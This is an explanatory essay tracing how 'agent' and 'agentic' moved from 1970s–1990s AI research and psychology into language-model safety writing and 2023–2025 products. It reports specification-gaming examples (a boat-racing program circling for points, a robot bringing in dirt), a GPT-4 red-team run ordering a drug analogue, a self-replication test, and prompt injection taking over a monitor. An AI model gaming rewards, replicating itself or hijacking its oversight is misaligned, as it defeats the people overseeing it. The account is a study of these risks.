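# How the word "agent" changed AI products and AI safety priorities

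## What did "agent" mean in AI before language models?

Since about 2023, companies have used "AI agent" to mean a language model that repeatedly chooses and takes actions through software tools until it reaches a goal or something stops it. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and it is the core of chatbots such as ChatGPT. A tool is any outside software the model can call, such as a calendar, a web browser or a payment service. "Agentic" describes systems that behave this way to some degree.

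"Agent" and "agentic" now name products, investment themes, benchmark categories and safety concerns, but both words are older than these uses. AI researchers have written about "agents" since at least 1973, and psychologists were calling people "agentic" in the 1960s. Language models improved quickly while the words were spreading, so it takes some care to separate the words' effects from changes that better models would have brought anyway.

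### The loop

A present-day agent consists of a model, a list of tools, and an ordinary program that connects them in a loop. Suppose a user asks for a half-hour budget meeting with a colleague next week. The program sends the model this request along with descriptions of tools that read calendars, book rooms, and send invitations. The model outputs text. When that text is a tool call, such as a request to read both calendars from Monday to Friday, the program carries out the call and adds the result to the model's next input.

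Suppose the calendars show that everyone is free on Tuesday at ten. The model's next output is a request for a room at that hour, and the booking system returns an error because every room is taken. With that error in its input, the model books a room for Thursday at two and sends the invitation. Its next output tells the user when the meeting is and contains no tool call, so the program stops. Programmers usually add other stopping conditions, such as a limit on steps or spending, or a pause for the user's approval before anything is sent.

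A chatbot giving a single reply to the same request could draft a polite email to the colleague, but it could not see either calendar, and the user would have to do the rest. *Beyond chatbots to agent AI workers* (2025), an Associated Press story published in the Jamaica Gleaner, describes chatbots as "all talk and no action".

A workflow would get further. The programmer fixes the order of steps in advance: read both calendars, take the first shared gap, have the model write the invitation, and send it. This is cheaper to run than the loop and easier to check, and in most weeks it would work just as well. But it fails when the rooms are full, unless the programmer wrote a branch for that case. So the difference is whether the programmer's code or the model's latest output determines the next step.

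Companies drew the line in much the same place in 2024. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) quotes the AI company Anthropic describing agents as systems whose models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". LangChain, which makes software for building such systems, defined an agent more loosely, as a system that uses a model "to decide the control flow of an application". Many products fall in between, following a fixed sequence at some points and letting the model choose at others.

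### Four older meanings

Bent's history of the word in AI starts with the actor model. *A Universal Modular ACTOR Formalism for Artificial Intelligence* (Hewitt, Bishop and Steiger, 1973) proposed building AI programs out of a single kind of object, the actor, which it described as "an active agent which plays a role on cue according to a script". Because an actor follows a script, it resembles the workflow more than the loop. Actors work by sending one another messages. Numbers, functions, databases and running processes all counted as actors, so the idea was a way of organizing computation and implied nothing about how intelligent any one actor was.

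Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, has a loop much more like that of today's agents. In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the learner and decision maker the agent and everything outside it the environment. At each time step, the agent receives some representation of the environment's state and selects an action. One step later, it receives a reward and a new state. A run is therefore a sequence of states, actions and rewards: S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂ and so on. The agent's goal is to maximize the expected total reward over the whole run, even if that means a smaller reward now.

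The booking agent fits most of this. The text so far serves as the state, and each tool call is an action. But the agent receives no numerical reward after each step while the product is in use, and its goal is stated only in the user's request.

Sutton and Barto also explain in a footnote that they chose the terms agent, environment and action "because they are meaningful to a wider audience". Engineers already used controller, controlled system and control signal for the same arrangement, and the different terms did not change the mathematics.

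*Intelligent Agents*, a textbook chapter by Russell and Norvig (1995), gives the broadest definition. An agent is anything we can regard as using sensors to take in its surroundings and effectors, such as a robot's motors, to act on them. A *rational* agent is one that, for every possible sequence of perceptions, takes the action it can expect to score best on some performance measure, given those perceptions and whatever knowledge its designer built in. People outside the agent set the measure, and Russell and Norvig warn that "you often get what you ask for". If a cleaning robot is measured by the amount of dirt it picks up, a clever one will bring in a load of dirt each morning and clean it up again. The textbook account of agents therefore included this kind of worry long before companies sold agents built on language models.

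Under this definition, a calculator's square-root function is an agent, and a clock is a degenerate one. Russell and Norvig accepted this because they meant the notion as "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization". They also use "autonomy" in an unusual sense, calling a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. They note that others use the word for machines not under a person's immediate control, and product descriptions now rely on this weaker sense.

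Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, surveyed the usage and found two notions in circulation. Under the weak notion, an agent is a computer system with four properties:

- autonomy: it operates without direct intervention by people and has some control over its own actions
- social ability: it communicates with other agents, and possibly with people
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there
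- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals

Under the strong notion, researchers also describe or build the system using concepts usually applied to humans, such as belief, intention and obligation. Wooldridge and Jennings explain that these concepts are useful when a system is too complicated to predict from its mechanism. For contrast, they borrow an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, in which a light switch is described as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. That description is coherent but unhelpful, because we already understand how the switch works.

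The booking agent qualifies under the weak notion, though it may not be pro-active enough, since it starts only when a user asks. In one scene, Wooldridge and Jennings imagined a more pro-active assistant that detects an email accepting its owner's conference paper and begins looking up travel options without being asked.

In "Intelligent Agents: Theory and Practice" (1995), Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings repeated a remark by Carl Hewitt, who developed the actor model, that the question "what is an agent?" is as embarrassing for agent researchers as "what is intelligence?" is for the rest of AI. They thought the lack of a definition might not matter if people were building useful things, but warned that without some discussion "agent" might become a "noise" term, "subject to both abuse and misuse".

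### The boom of the 1990s

Some of that abuse had already begun. In *A Perspective on Software Agents Research*, a 1999 review from British Telecom's laboratories, Nwana and Ndumu say "agent" became a buzzword in about 1994, and they link this to the World Wide Web taking off at the same time. That year the consultancy Ovum published a report calling intelligent agents "the new revolution in software". Wooldridge and Jennings cite an Ovum forecast of $3.5 billion a year worldwide by 2000. Nwana's *Software Agents* (1996) uses other Ovum figures to give a forecast of $3.9 billion or more for the United States and Europe alone, which is higher than the worldwide forecast, and compares it with an estimated $476 million in 1995. Nwana found such predictions "perhaps overly optimistic", but warned in the same paper that any information-based organisation that stayed out of agents might be committing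 "commercial hara-kiri".

The most ambitious product was Telescript, a technology for sending small programs across networks to run errands. In *Telescript Technologies at Heart of Next-Generation Electronic Services* (1994), its maker, General Magic, promised agents that would do anything from sorting mail to shopping. The telephone company AT&T used Telescript to build a network called PersonaLink, which it opened in September 1994 to owners of two handheld devices, the Sony Magic Link and the Motorola Envoy. The trade magazine IndustryWeek described how shopping would work once more merchants had joined. A user would ask for a dozen roses and two theatre tickets, the agent would search the network's florists and ticket sellers for the cheapest bouquet and the best seats, and the user would press a button to pay.

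PersonaLink lasted less than two years. *AT&T May Unplug PersonaLink Network* (Los Angeles Times, 1996) reported that it was the only commercial online service using Telescript and had failed to attract much business. That July, AT&T (1996) told customers it would close the service on August 30 as part of a move from proprietary networks to the Internet.

*Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers* (MIT News, 1995) describes prototypes from Pattie Maes's group at the MIT Media Lab. One was a calendar agent that found times when every participant was free and took account of which meetings had priority. Another, Maxims, learned from how a user handled email and, after enough examples, suggested what to do with each new message. Maes expected her mail system to become a product within about two years, according to a collection of old predictions at Elon University.

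Nwana describes a more elaborate system at Carnegie Mellon University for hosting visitors. It looked up the visitor's interests, picked suitable faculty from personnel databases, and wrote to their calendar agents, or emailed those who had none. It then collated the answers and booked the rooms, checking with a human organizer throughout the process. These steps sound like a workflow. *An Experiment in the Design of Software Agents*, which describes another visitor-scheduling system, lists what its developers concluded deployment would require, including reliability and security.

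At the other end of the range, Jennings (1995) noted that people were using "agent" even for the Tip Wizard in Microsoft's Excel 5, which gave advice to spreadsheet users. Nwana found an author who counted print monitors and automatic fax redial as agents. Leonard Foner, then a researcher at MIT, complained in 1993 that most commercial agents were "barely autonomous, unless a regularly-scheduled batch job counts". Buyers now call this kind of labeling "agent washing".

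In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996), Franklin and Graesser reviewed about a dozen published definitions of "agent" and suspected that each had grown out of the examples its author had in mind. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and does so in a way that affects what it senses later. The agenda may come from a designer.

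Under Franklin and Graesser's definition, a payroll program is not an agent, because its output does not normally change what it reads next and because it runs once and then "goes into a coma" until someone calls it again. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, though one that corrects text as a person types might qualify. A thermostat does qualify, which Franklin and Graesser accepted as a consequence of having a definition.

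Their criterion still distinguishes between the systems in the meeting example. The single chatbot reply fails it, and so does the fixed workflow, which runs once and stops. The loop arguably passes, at least while it is running, because the result of trying to book a room becomes part of the model's next input. But a thermostat passes for the same reason, so meeting the criterion doesn't indicate how capable or dangerous a system is.

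### What became of the boom

In 1999, Nwana and Ndumu gave a gloomy assessment of agent research. They listed the obstacles facing a personal agent that arranges a trip from a town near London to the American east coast. The agent had to find the right services on a changing network, exchange messages and share a vocabulary with them, get answers from old airline databases, plan the journey, and then watch for strikes and bad weather. They thought researchers were making adequate progress on the planning, largely by borrowing from earlier AI.

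Nwana and Ndumu worried most about giving agents a shared vocabulary. A program could not interpret "first leg" without the context that it referred to a trip. Web pages did not help, because they were laid out for human readers, and software that had learned to extract facts from a page had to learn again when the page changed. Nwana and Ndumu could name hardly any deployed systems of cooperating agents, and they saw much "re-labelling" of old concepts.

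Researchers argued for two decades over whether agents had found practical use. In *Where Are All the Intelligent Agents?*, Hendler (2007) found much research and talk but few real-world implementations. In *The Agents Are All Busy Doing Stuff!*, McBurney and Luck (2007) replied that agent technologies were pervasive. Both could be right if the software that worked had gone into use under other names. In *Agents are Dead. Long live Agents!*, Dignum and Dignum (2020), after more than 25 years in the field, wrote that agents had not delivered on their promise in online commerce, web services, games or social simulation. They blamed the lack of a platform that outsiders could readily use, and models of reasoning that left out essential parts of the problem. In video games, for instance, the standard theories covered a character's goals but not how to move its body.

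This makes the 1990s a useful comparison for what came after 2023. The word, the forecasts and the press attention all arrived while software still could not reliably read an ordinary web page. Conferences and product launches followed, but nobody produced a working travel agent. Language models overcome much of the vocabulary problem because they have learned from text that people wrote for one another. The label "agent" played no obvious part in that technical change.

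### "Agentic" in psychology

Psychologists used the adjective "agentic" to describe humans. Kaur's CNN article *In the AI industry, 'agentic' takes on a life of its own* reports that the Oxford English Dictionary cites an early use from 1966, when the psychologist David Bakan applied the word to the self-assertive qualities of the psyche. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (Botti, 2025) credits its spread to Albert Bandura's 1986 book *Social Foundations of Thought and Action*. (Botti places the first use in the 1970s, which the dictionary's citation contradicts.) For Bandura, agentic people act intentionally, make decisions and exercise control over their surroundings; they initiate actions as well as react to events.

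Franklin and Graesser had noticed that "agent" in everyday use can mean either one who acts or one who acts in place of another with permission. Psychologists' "agentic" belongs with the first sense, so it is an awkward fit for a software product that books meetings, which is sold to act in someone's place. Kaur illustrates the two senses with baseball, where a free agent can sign with any willing team and a player's agent has to negotiate as the player wishes.

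### Four tests for a label effect

A label effect is a change in products, money or safety work caused by the word itself rather than by the technology it names. The best evidence for one would be a change that came after the word came into use, that decision-makers attributed to the category, and that did not happen where people didn't use the term. Such cases are rare, so it helps to ask four questions separately.

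1. Did the change come after the word? If it was already under way, the word did not start it. Coming later proves little by itself. The main agent conferences began between 1995 and 1997, after the word had caught on, but the Web was spreading in the same years and could explain much of the interest.
2. Did sellers rename old products without changing them? If so, the word may have moved money, but it did not alter what anyone built. Foner's batch jobs are the model here.
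3. Did the same change happen where people did not use the word? If it did, better technology is the likelier cause. Control engineers worked with the loop of reinforcement learning and called its decision maker a controller.
4. Did the people who made the decision give the category as their reason? Stated reasons can be window dressing, and a budget or a binding policy that names agents counts for more than a press release. When AT&T closed PersonaLink, the reason it gave was the Internet, so the closure is poor evidence that the company had turned against agents as such.

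## Who first called language models "agentic", and why?

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether a model like GPT-3 might engage in "agentic planning", though someone may well have described language models this way earlier. A group of 22 researchers used the word in February 2023, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote of increasingly "agentic" behavior in language models when it released GPT-4 that March. OpenAI also put "Agentic AI Systems" in the title of a white paper in December 2023. Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, helped popularize the adjective. Digiday's *WTF is agentic AI?*, an explainer on what AI agents could do for human resources departments, credits him with coining "agentic AI" in June 2024, but that was six months after OpenAI's white paper.

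Most of these earlier writers worried about what agentic systems might do. Much of their reasoning came from an argument in the 2010s over whether advanced AI should take actions at all.

### Tool AI and agent AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. People kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why he would not recommend it. One of his complaints was that the institute's staff assumed a superhuman AI would be an agent.

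Karnofsky's example of a tool, as opposed to an agent, was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can then change the settings, follow the route or ignore it. He wrote out the difference as two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action, A, would maximize some parameter, P, given a fixed set of data. The tool then summarizes the calculation for a person, including the likely consequences of A and the other options that scored well, while the agent executes A. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows it, they can choose whether to build a tool or an agent.

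Karnofsky thought a tool would be far safer than an agent. It might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would not be instructed to maximize a given quantity in the world, so he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone. People could inspect its reasoning and use it to test a proposed goal before giving that goal to an agent. He also expected tools to be the default, since nearly all existing software already worked as a tool or easily could.

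Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, disputed both points in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He argued that a programmer has to give the system some criterion for choosing which plans to show people, and that this criterion can go wrong even though showing plans sounds harmless in English. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system, which is scored on the accuracy of its predictions, replies that he is certain to die soon. The patient despairs and ends his life, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

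Yudkowsky pointed out that most software acts without asking. A computer reallocates its memory and a car adjusts its fuel mix without first suggesting the change on a screen, because asking a person would take too much effort or add too little.

Karnofsky had already heard a related objection, that people would build agents anyway to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that a programmer reckless enough to do this would also ignore any theory of safe goals, so the remedy was security measures to stop such people. This answer applies better to a rogue programmer than to an ordinary company that builds agents because its customers want their errands done.

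The essayist Gwern Branwen made the commercial case for agents in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). If a person causes half the delay in each of a trading program's decisions, even an infinitely fast program can only double the firm's speed. The better the software gets, the more the person holds it back. In chess tournaments where people and programs played as teams, people at first added strength by choosing among the programs' suggested moves, but from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games. Branwen also thought that buyers had never really wanted advice and used it as a substitute for the result, as people use directions when they want to be at their destination.

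Branwen's second argument was that agents would be more intelligent as well as more useful. A system that can act can choose which data to collect, how long to compute and which outside software to consult. An agent can also behave as a tool by only communicating, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool. He noted that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

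The economic argument has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, similarly explains that AI companies try to make their models agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. The argument about intelligence is harder to judge. GPT-3 and GPT-4 got most of their abilities from predicting text that people had already written, which is about as tool-like as training can be, and developers added browsers and code runners afterwards. Branwen could reply that he counted many things as actions, including how a neural network weights different parts of its input. But if that is an action, language models were partly agents from the start, and the claim that tools gain from agency is much less surprising.

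Some people still argue for building AI as tools rather than agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) concludes that the safest form of AI is "strictly non-agentic".

### "Agentic" as a warning

Carlsmith cited both Karnofsky and Branwen in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which he wrote in 2021. He used "agentic planning" to mean making and carrying out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of how the world works. He stressed planning because people readily say that a thermostat is "trying" to keep a house warm, but rarely say it is planning to. His definition includes AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, but excludes thermostats, which Franklin and Graesser's 1996 definition had included.

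Carlsmith left open whether GPT-3 was agentic. He wrote that one could imagine such a model planning as it generated text, but that the text alone might not show whether it was. In his view, a model that writes a business plan on request does not count as agentic unless it produces the plan to promote some objective of its own.

Carlsmith gave three reasons to expect developers to build agentic planners. Planning is useful for many tasks people want done, it may be the most efficient way to develop other abilities, and it may emerge without developers intending it in systems trained for something else, such as predicting text. He illustrated the second reason with a world in which the cheapest tables to make are of flammable wood. Manufacturers would have an incentive to make flammable tables even if buyers would pay just as much for fireproof ones. Carlsmith put most weight on usefulness,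 and said it would be a substantial comfort if agentic planning turned out not to be needed. He also warned that people have a poor record of predicting which human abilities a machine will need for a given task.

The adjective reached a wider audience in February 2023, with a paper for researchers who study unfair and unaccountable algorithms. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, wanted this community to anticipate harms instead of documenting them afterwards. They named four properties that make a system more agentic, particularly in combination:

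- underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal without anyone spelling out the method
- directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world with no person in between
- goal-directedness: how far it behaves as though someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective
- long-term planning: how far its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach into the distant future

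They give the example of a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, reads the papers, follows the references and writes the document. A more agentic system needs only the topic. It does the searching itself, and the user no longer decides which papers are relevant.

Chan and colleagues treated agency as a matter of degree for two reasons. Philosophers, sociologists and computer scientists all define it differently, so a yes-or-no definition would have started a dispute. Chan and colleagues also wanted to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do, and for that they only needed to show that control was decreasing. They distinguished agency from autonomy, which in their scheme corresponds mostly to directness of impact. They count a factory robot as autonomous but not as an agent, because it may run for months without an operator but does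 only what its makers specified.

The harms they expected were mostly slow and spread across society. They cited evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have helped push up rents across the United States. A recommendation system trained to keep people engaged over months has an incentive to make their tastes more predictable, since users with predictable tastes are easier to retain. As institutions hand more decisions to such systems, people in general could lose power, or power could become concentrated among the few who build and own the systems. They also included a category for harms nobody had identified yet, and gave the example of a program that was supposed to win a boat-racing video game but kept driving in circles because circling scored more points than finishing.

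Few of these examples involve chatbots. In early 2023, the clearest cases of systems trained to pursue goals over time were game-playing programs and recommendation engines. Language models appear in the paper as a newer, less certain case.

Chan and colleagues argued that calling software an agent need not remove its makers' responsibility, since employers can be liable for harm their employees cause. Their suggested remedies fit less well with their definition of agency. For example, they suggested barring systems above some threshold of agency from fields such as finance and health care, but this would require measuring agency, and they acknowledged that work on metrics was only beginning.

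OpenAI used the word a month later, in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). In a section on risky behaviors that might emerge in more powerful models, it listed long-term planning, seeking power and behavior that is "increasingly 'agentic'". Its explanation of the word closely matches three of the four properties above and leaves out directness of impact. OpenAI added that it did not intend the word to humanize language models or suggest sentience.

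### Reasoning and acting in turn

Meanwhile, programmers had found a simple way to make language models act. In October 2022, Shunyu Yao and colleagues published ReAct, a method whose name combines "reasoning" and "acting". The model first writes a line of reasoning about what to do next, then a line naming a tool and the input for it. The tool's result comes back as an observation, as in the meeting example, and the model continues. Writing out its reasoning helps the model choose an action, and it can use the observation to correct that reasoning.

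OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* includes a run of this kind. A red teamer, an expert hired to look for dangerous uses, gave an early version of GPT-4 six tools, including a chemistry literature search, a patent search and a way to place orders, and asked it to find and buy an unpatented compound similar to the leukemia drug dasatinib. The model first searched the literature and found the name of a related compound, AZD0530. It passed that name to a tool for modifying molecules, which returned an error because it accepted only a notation that spells out a molecule's structure as text. The model then reasoned that it needed the compound in this notation and called a different tool to get it.

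The red teamer found purchasable alternatives this way. The supplier of one required a university or laboratory address, but the parcel still arrived at the red teamer's home. The drug was fairly harmless, but OpenAI was concerned that someone could start from a dangerous compound instead.

OpenAI also let the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, test whether GPT-4 could keep itself running without human help. The center put the model in a loop that let it run code and delegate tasks to copies of itself, and checked whether the resulting program could earn money and set up more copies. It could not, at least in preliminary tests on pre-release versions with no extra training for the task.

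In the spring of 2023, AutoGPT and BabyAGI brought such loops to the public as free programs that anyone with access to OpenAI's models could run. Chan and colleagues, in a later revision of their paper, described AutoGPT as chaining together any number of GPT-4 calls to pursue a high-level task on the user's computer. BabyAGI kept a to-do list. One call to the model carried out the first task, another added new tasks based on the result, and a third put the list in order.

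These programs could produce plans and start on them, but they often made no progress. Yonadav Shavit, a policy researcher at OpenAI, described a favorite example in a talk posted in April 2024. A user had told an agent to optimize its own code. The agent first reasoned that it should create a new agent for the task, and it gave the new agent the same instruction. The new agent did the same, and so on down the chain. In science fiction this instruction begins a runaway process of self-improvement, but Shavit observed that here the agent "sort of procrastinates" (*Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, 2024).

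Shavit said that this wave of language model agents had inspired OpenAI's interest in agentic AI. By that account, the software came before the policy work, which matters when judging whether the label itself had an effect. Neither "agent" nor "agentic" appears in the title of the ReAct paper or in the names AutoGPT and BabyAGI.

### OpenAI's white paper

In December 2023, OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, in which Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues suggested how to keep such systems safe and decide who is responsible for them. They took the term "agentic AI systems" from Chan and colleagues and used it for a similar reason, because they saw no clear line between an agent and a system like GPT-4. They defined "agenticness" as how far a system "can adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision", and divided it into four components.

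Goal complexity is how hard the goal would be for a person and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. A model that answers questions about law and programming has higher goal complexity than one that only sorts questions into those two subjects. Environmental complexity depends on the settings in which the system works, so a program that plays every board game well rates higher than one that plays only chess. Adaptability is the ability to cope with the unexpected, which human customer service staff have and rule-based phone menus lack. Independent execution is how reliably the system reaches its goals with little human help, as when a car can drive itself under certain conditions.

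Unlike Chan and colleagues' properties, most of these components measure success. An agent that spends a user's money on the wrong thing without asking has a very direct impact on the world, so it looks quite agentic by Chan and colleagues' account but less so by OpenAI's, because it did not achieve the goal. Shavit and colleagues say that agenticness is distinct from how well a system performs a given task, but their definition makes the two hard to separate. It also makes "agentic" something of a compliment, and the white paper has a section on benefits. For instance, a radiology system that could write reports and ask patients follow-up questions might leave a radiologist time for many more patients than one that only classifies images.

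In their main example of a failure, a user who does not live in Japan asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. (In his talk, Shavit changed the order to a California roll and put the price at $2,000.) The developer of the model could have made it more reliable. The deployer, which builds the product around the model and connects the tools, could have required approval for purchases. The user could have kept the credit card away from software known to be unreliable, and even the airline could have required a human's consent. Since any of them could have prevented the loss, each can blame the others.

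Shavit and colleagues wanted at least one person or organization to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. Their proposal was that everyone should agree in advance on what each party ought to do, so that after an accident people could see who had failed to do it. They offered seven practices as a start, with a list of unsolved problems for each:

1. Test the agent on its intended task. Small error rates add up over long tasks: if each step succeeds 95% of the time and errors are independent, a 20-step task succeeds only about 36% of the time. Testing each kind of step separately helps, but it doesn't show whether the agent can chain them together.
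2. Limit what the agent can do, and require approval for high-stakes actions. People who must approve too many actions start to approve everything, and an agent that may send email could persuade someone else to take a forbidden step.
3. Give the agent cautious defaults, such as a presumption that users don't want their money spent. It should also ask when the request is unclear, though not so often that it becomes a nuisance.
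4. Let users see the agent's actions and its written reasoning. The reasoning may run to thousands of words, and models do not always rely on what they write down.
5. Have a second AI system monitor the first. This can double the running cost, and a prompt injection, text planted by an attacker to take control of a model, might take over the monitor too.
6. Make agents traceable to the people behind them, perhaps with an identifier that a bank could demand before a transaction. Criminals would have strong reasons to forge one.
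7. Make sure someone can always switch the agent off. If it stops after sending two of five meeting invitations, a script prepared beforehand should tell those two people that the meeting may not happen.

Shavit and colleagues said that these practices were not enough, even for existing systems. None of the practices covered how to protect agents from hijacking by attackers, which the researchers expected to be a significant challenge. They also repeated a version of Branwen's argument as a warning about races to adopt agents. In their example, a software company that suspects a rival of shipping unreviewed AI-written code may feel pressure to do the same, until both have insecure products that neither wanted.

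On the web page for Shavit and colleagues' paper, OpenAI offered grants of $10,000 to $100,000 for research into the effects of agentic AI and how to make it safe. This is one of the few early cases of safety funding that named agentic AI as its subject. It is modest evidence that the word itself influenced safety priorities, because the sums were small for a company of OpenAI's size and the new software already existed.

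### Ng's invitation

In his June 2024 letter, *Welcoming Diverse Approaches Keeps Machine Learning Strong*, Ng argued that machine learning had grown partly because its senior members never told anyone that their work was not really machine learning. Introductory courses even include linear regression, which Legendre and Gauss were using in the early 1800s. About 20 years before the letter, some statistics departments had said of machine learning "that's not really statistics", and Ng thought this was one reason the new field grew up mostly in computer science.

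Ng saw the same kind of argument starting over what counted as an agent. More and more people were building systems that fell between a single prompt to a model, which clearly was not an agent, and a system that planned, used tools and worked through many steps on its own, which clearly was. Using the noun meant deciding whether each system was an agent or not. With the adjective, Ng wrote, people could discuss all of these systems and count every one as part of "this growing movement". Newcomers could start with simple "agentic workflows" and make them more sophisticated over time.

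Ng does not claim in the letter to have invented the word. He says he chose it a few months earlier. He had noticed that both technical and non-technical people said "agent", while mainly technical people said "agentic", at least "for now". He therefore thought an article about agentic workflows was more likely to come from someone who understood the technology and less likely to be "marketing fluff". This reasoning makes sense only if other people were already using the word.

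The research firm Gartner took up the term later that year, and Digiday was soon explaining it to human resources staff as "the latest term du jour". Engineers kept using it too, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) is a textbook for a graduate course. Readers can therefore no longer infer much about a writer from the word.

Both Ng and Chan's group treated "agentic" as a matter of degree, but for nearly opposite purposes. This let the people issuing warnings discuss a danger before it had fully arrived, without first proving that GPT-4 was an agent. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) later cited the four properties from 2023 as the source of the new risks from agents, which can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot usually does harm through a person who acts on its output.

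For Ng, treating "agentic" as a matter of degree made it easier for people to join in. A programmer who had connected three model calls in a fixed order, with no loop, could describe the result as somewhat agentic, learn from people building more ambitious systems, and go on to build one. A company selling the same three calls could also accurately describe them as somewhat agentic.

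## How did "agent" become a product category?

In November 2023, OpenAI used the word "agents" for something it hoped to offer later. By July 2025, ChatGPT had a feature called "agent". That October, Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, added "Agentforce" to the names of about two dozen products, and less than a year later it removed the word from some of the biggest. Over the same period, AI products went from drafting text to fixing bugs and operating a web browser, though companies did not always call these products agents.

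| Launch | Product | Maker's word for it | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | OpenAI's GPTs | custom versions of ChatGPT | plugins |
| Nov 2023 | OpenAI's Assistants API | assistant | chat completions |
| Mar 2024 | Cognition's Devin | AI software engineer | no earlier product |
| Sep 2024 | Salesforce's Agentforce | autonomous agents | copilot, assistant |
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic's computer use | a capability of its Claude model | tool use |
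| Dec 2024 | Google's Gemini 2.0 | model for the "agentic era" | multimodal model |
| Jan 2025 | OpenAI's Operator | agent | no earlier product |
| Feb 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Code | tool for agentic coding | no earlier product |
| May 2025 | OpenAI's Codex | software engineering agent | a 2021 model, also called Codex |
| Jul 2025 | ChatGPT agent | agent | Operator and deep research |

### Plugins, GPTs and assistants

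A GPT, in OpenAI's sense, was a version of ChatGPT that a paying user set up for one purpose. The user wrote instructions, uploaded reference material and switched on skills such as web search or data analysis. OpenAI's *Introducing GPTs* (2023) gives modest examples, such as learning the rules of a board game or designing stickers.

Developers could also give a GPT "actions", which connected it to outside services such as an email inbox or an online shop. Actions replaced ChatGPT's plugins, which OpenAI had introduced that March. They gave developers more control over how the model called their software but served much the same purpose, and a developer could reuse the file that described an existing plugin.

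OpenAI mentioned agents only in a passage about privacy and safety. It wrote that people would "eventually" be able to give GPTs real-world tasks, and that the AI field often called such systems "agents". It said it wanted to move toward them in small steps to give society time to adapt. It promised more analysis soon, and published its white paper on agentic systems the next month.

Journalists used the word "agent" more freely. The newsletter Platformer headlined its account of the launch *How OpenAI is building a path toward AI agents*. In *Exploring GPTs*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) recalled thinking at first that GPTs were little more than "ChatGPT in a trench coat", though after more use he began to see glimpses of something better.

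On the same day, OpenAI released the Assistants API, an interface that let other companies build OpenAI's models into their own programs. The company's *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023) describes it as a first step toward "agent-like experiences". An assistant had instructions, extra knowledge, and tools for running Python code, looking things up in documents, and calling functions the developer had defined.

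The Python tool could run code repeatedly as the model worked toward a solution. An assistant that runs code, reads the error and tries again follows the same loop as in the meeting example. A developer could therefore have built a simple agent with this interface on its first day, though OpenAI sold the parts under a more modest name.

In March 2025 OpenAI began replacing the name "assistant" with "agent". It released a set of building blocks that included the Agents SDK, and said it planned to retire the Assistants API in 2026. By then the tools included web search and computer control, so customers got new abilities as well as a new name.

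### Devin and the job title

The startup Cognition launched Devin on March 12, 2024, as an "AI software engineer." Wu (2024), in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, described a "tireless, skilled teammate" with a command line, a code editor and a browser inside an isolated computer. The word "agents" appears only once in the post, in a description of a benchmark. According to Outlook Business' *Cognition AI Launches Devin, World's First AI Software Engineer*, Cognition also called Devin an "autonomous agent."

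Devin fits the definition of an agent much better than GPTs did. In one demonstration, it took a bug report for a mathematics library, set up the code, reproduced the bug, and wrote and tested a fix. Cognition also tried it on paid jobs from the freelancing site Upwork. Wu promised it could carry out engineering tasks "requiring thousands of decisions".

The measured results were weaker than that promise. Devin resolved about 14% of a sample of real software issues without help, compared with about 2% for the best earlier system. Most people couldn't check the claims themselves because Cognition offered only early access and a waiting list. By contrast, any ChatGPT Plus subscriber could soon try a GPT.

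### Salesforce: from copilot to agent

Companies use Salesforce's software to record their customers, sales and support requests. On February 27, 2024, Salesforce (2024) opened a public test of Einstein Copilot, a "conversational AI assistant" for the employees who work with those records. Its "reasoning engine" passed an employee's request to a language model and worked out which actions to take from a built-in library. Salesforce said it could combine these actions into "dynamic multi-step plans". For example, it could close a support case and open a sales opportunity when an employee asked for both. When the product went on general sale on April 25, Salesforce (2024) still called it an assistant.

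Salesforce began to use the word "agent" in the summer of 2024. On August 22, Salesforce (2024) announced two "fully autonomous" sales agents under the Einstein name. One would answer potential customers' questions and book meetings with them, and the other would play a buyer so that salespeople could practice. Goldman (2024) reported in Fortune on September 5 that Marc Benioff, the chief executive, was talking of a "hard pivot" to a new platform called Agentforce.

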